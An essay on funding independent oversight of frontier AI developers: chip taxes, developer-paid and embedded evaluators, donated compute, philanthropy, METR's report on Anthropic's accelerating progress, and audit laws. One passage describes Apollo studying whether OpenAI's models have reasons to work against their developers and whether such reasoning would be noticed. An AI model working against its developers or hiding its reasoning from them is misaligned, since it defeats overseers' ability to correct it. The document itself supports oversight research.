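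The GPU tax Jones suggests would be simpler to collect, because a handful of companies sell most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build. If $20 billion of that went on taxable chips, a 1 percent tax would raise $200 million from that one data centre, more than twice CAISI's recommended annual budget.

But the tax would raise that money only once, when the developer bought the chips, whereas inspectors need salaries every year. Revenue would drop sharply if chip sales fell, even though the installed chips would still be running dangerous models. The government would need to save part of the revenue from good years.

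The tax would also fall on chips used for weather forecasts, medical research and safety research itself. Refunds could correct this, but they would raise the same disputes about what counts as safety that make minimum shares hard to enforce. A US tax on chips installed domestically would encourage developers to build abroad, unless it also covered exports or the foreign data centres of US companies.

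A chip tax is better suited to funding general safety research than to funding inspections of particular developers. Everyone benefits from the research, so a broad tax is a reasonable way to pay for it. A few large developers create the need for inspections, and a levy can charge them the cost. Neither the tax nor the levy gives inspectors the right to enter a data centre or see an unreleased model, which a legislature would have to grant separately.

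### Audits that the developer pays for

A developer can hire an outside auditor much faster than a government can create an agency. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work and that Anthropic will pay for it directly. Each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

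Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should embed with a developer while doing other significant business with it. For example, if a hypothetical auditor earned $5 million from an audit and $100 million from selling the same client's products, a damaging report would put $105 million at risk. The auditor may still be honest, but the public has less reason to rely on it.

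According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators are expected to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. Accenture's arrangement doesn't meet that standard. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the rules on funding evaluators, and it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

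Developer-funded audits could work better if the developer didn't choose the auditor. A public agency could collect a fixed fee from the developer, assign an auditor, and pay the auditor when it delivers its report, whatever the report concludes. The developer then couldn't reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

### Donated compute

In October 2026 Nvidia pledged compute worth $50 million a year, about 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualised compute spending. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for one H100, the pledge would keep about 1,900 H100s running all year. Anthropic had the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025.

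The gift could still pay for nearly 2,800 experiments the size of Anthropic's April demonstration, but the amount of computing it provides depends on how the donor prices it. If Nvidia valued an hour on a chip at $6 when others rented the same chip for $3, the pledge would provide half as much computing as the same money would buy elsewhere.

Researchers could use donated chips to study open models, or to train small models to misbehave and then test whether their methods detect the misbehavior. They couldn't use the chips to examine Claude or GPT-6 Astra without the developers' cooperation.

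Nvidia also earns its money from selling chips to developers, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. The company would have a commercial reason to prefer research that makes AI easier to sell over research that might lead a government to limit training. This motive isn't evidence of interference, but a donor can remove much of the doubt by committing the chips for several years and letting an independent panel decide who uses them.

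The company being assessed may supply the compute. According to Zvi, OpenAI will give Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, the tools and compute it needs for independent testing. This is practical because the models are already on OpenAI's systems, but Apollo would have no means of continuing if OpenAI withdrew them.

### Philanthropy and company shares

Donors now provide sums comparable to a public budget. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. In October the funder Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in general support, after a separate $600,000 grant for compute in July, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Epoch AI studies the industry and doesn't audit developers, but the July grant shows that a donor can fund an outside group's compute separately.

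| | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended CAISI budget, one year | $84 million | 18 hours |
| METR's new commitments, over an unspecified period | About $71 million | 16 hours |
| Nvidia's pledge, one year | $50 million | 11 hours |
| Coefficient Giving's support for Epoch AI | $22.7 million | 5 hours |
| Epoch AI's compute grant | $600,000 | 8 minutes |

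Funding several more bodies like METR would be a minor expense for the industry compared with what developers spend. Oversight doesn't need to match that spending, because checking a model is much cheaper than building it.

METR takes no funding from AI companies, and its rules bar donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. But it uses significant amounts of free tokens from AI companies. A company could stop supplying them, and replacing them would cost money.

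The rule on employees may cost METR a lot of money. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which could create one of the largest pools of charitable money in the field, but METR can't take gifts they direct while they work at the company. A foundation that chose its own grants might avoid the problem, though people would reasonably ask how independent the foundation was.

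The same question applies to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and holds much of its wealth in OpenAI shares. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and "AI resilience", which includes work on reducing AI's risks, so only part of the money is for safety. The foundation's grants can pay for useful safety research, but a group that depended on them would be badly placed to audit OpenAI, because the foundation also appoints the company's directors.

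Anthropic's new public benefit fund isn't an oversight budget either. The company said in October that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to the fund, plus another 2 percent, at the board's discretion, for every 50 percent rise in its value above an undisclosed baseline. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* lists possible uses such as donations to non-profits, direct payments to particular groups of people and help with AI's effects on jobs, none of which involves examining Anthropic.

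The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic has not yet explained how it will be governed. Even if the fund paid for oversight, its money would depend on Anthropic's share price. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, the fund would hold $50 billion in shares. A report that cut the company's value by a tenth would then cost the fund $5 billion, so an overseer that relied on the fund would lose money by reporting a serious problem.

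### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best test so far of what a donor-funded body can achieve. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason.

Answering that question required information that no outsider could buy. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of how efficient its methods had become, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of this material. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld data that METR asked for.

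METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

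METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It attributed most of the change to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and Infobae reports METR's rough estimate of that share as 80 percent. Employees who answered informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

The doubling may be overstated, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports that METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence.

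Anthropic estimated the pace at 1.7 times the old one in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because METR had access to models that Anthropic hadn't released and included them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

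METR published this finding even though it was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slowdown in September and which was about to sell its shares to the public. In May, METR (2026) had also written that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic paid METR nothing for either review, so it had no fee to withhold.

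METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR could say only that the redactions existed and which findings depended on them. METR told readers that they would have to rely on its judgment more than it thought ideal.

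Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason matters because a faster race would increase the danger that METR was studying. It justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but a government body that can protect secrets could still see it. Zvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. CAISI could obtain such reports routinely if it had the staff and the legal power.

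The finding also had no automatic effect. METR could inform Anthropic's decision but had no power to make the company act on the finding. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher describing her colleagues' work, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic replied that it would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against that policy.

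### Evaluators inside the companies

The November assessment began before Anthropic's embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it. On 15 October Anthropic announced that, under the programme, six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly like that of its own risk teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

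The publication terms look better than those of the November report. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. How much better the terms are depends on how narrowly Anthropic reads the redaction categories. If it can remove details of what is speeding up its research, readers of the next report will face the same problem.

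Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier study narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report under the lowest tier's terms.

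Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. But banks can't choose their inspectors, while Anthropic and OpenAI select their evaluators. Experts worry that this affects the evaluators' independence, Reuters reported in an article carried by CNA. Reuters had also reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible.

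OpenAI has moved more slowly. Under its November agreements, six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months. That is two person-years to cover a company with many models in development. The team will study whether training gave models a reason to work against their developers, whether tests or internal use have revealed such behaviour, and whether OpenAI would notice the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports.

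Under the publication terms Zvi describes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. If an employee describes a problem that left no written record, Apollo might therefore be unable to publish the full warning.

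Both programmes let outsiders see more than they could a year earlier. But they are small, voluntary and only weeks old, and neither company has yet had to publish a report by its embedded evaluators that it badly wanted to suppress.

### Audit laws as a source of steady demand

A group that depends on grants and invitations can't easily hire people on five-year contracts. A law requiring audits would give it a more predictable income. Illinois and California have both moved towards requiring outside checks on large developers, though Becker's bill in California is still a proposal. If a law covered ten developers and each paid $5 million a year, auditors would share $50 million every year. That would equal Nvidia's pledge, but in money auditors could spend on staff.

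One state's law can create demand for audits well beyond its borders, because developers sell the same models nationwide. But Congress could override that law, and an audit firm would hesitate to train 50 specialists for a market that might disappear in its second year. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as the company's proposal.

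Like Anthropic's draft bill, that proposal would require outside evaluators to conduct and publish reviews. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Anthropic also wants governments and industry to make sure evaluators have funding and access. Its summary doesn't settle who would pay or who would choose the evaluator.

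The kind of auditor the law supports depends on those details. Suppose a strict firm finds serious faults in six out of ten audits and a lenient one finds them in one out of ten. If developers can choose, most of the new money may go to the lenient firm, and the law will fund weaker oversight than METR provides on donations. Few groups can do this work today, so a sudden requirement would also draw in firms with little experience of testing AI. A legislature could start with the largest developers, have an agency assign auditors from an approved list, and give those auditors the same legal right of access that bank examiners have.
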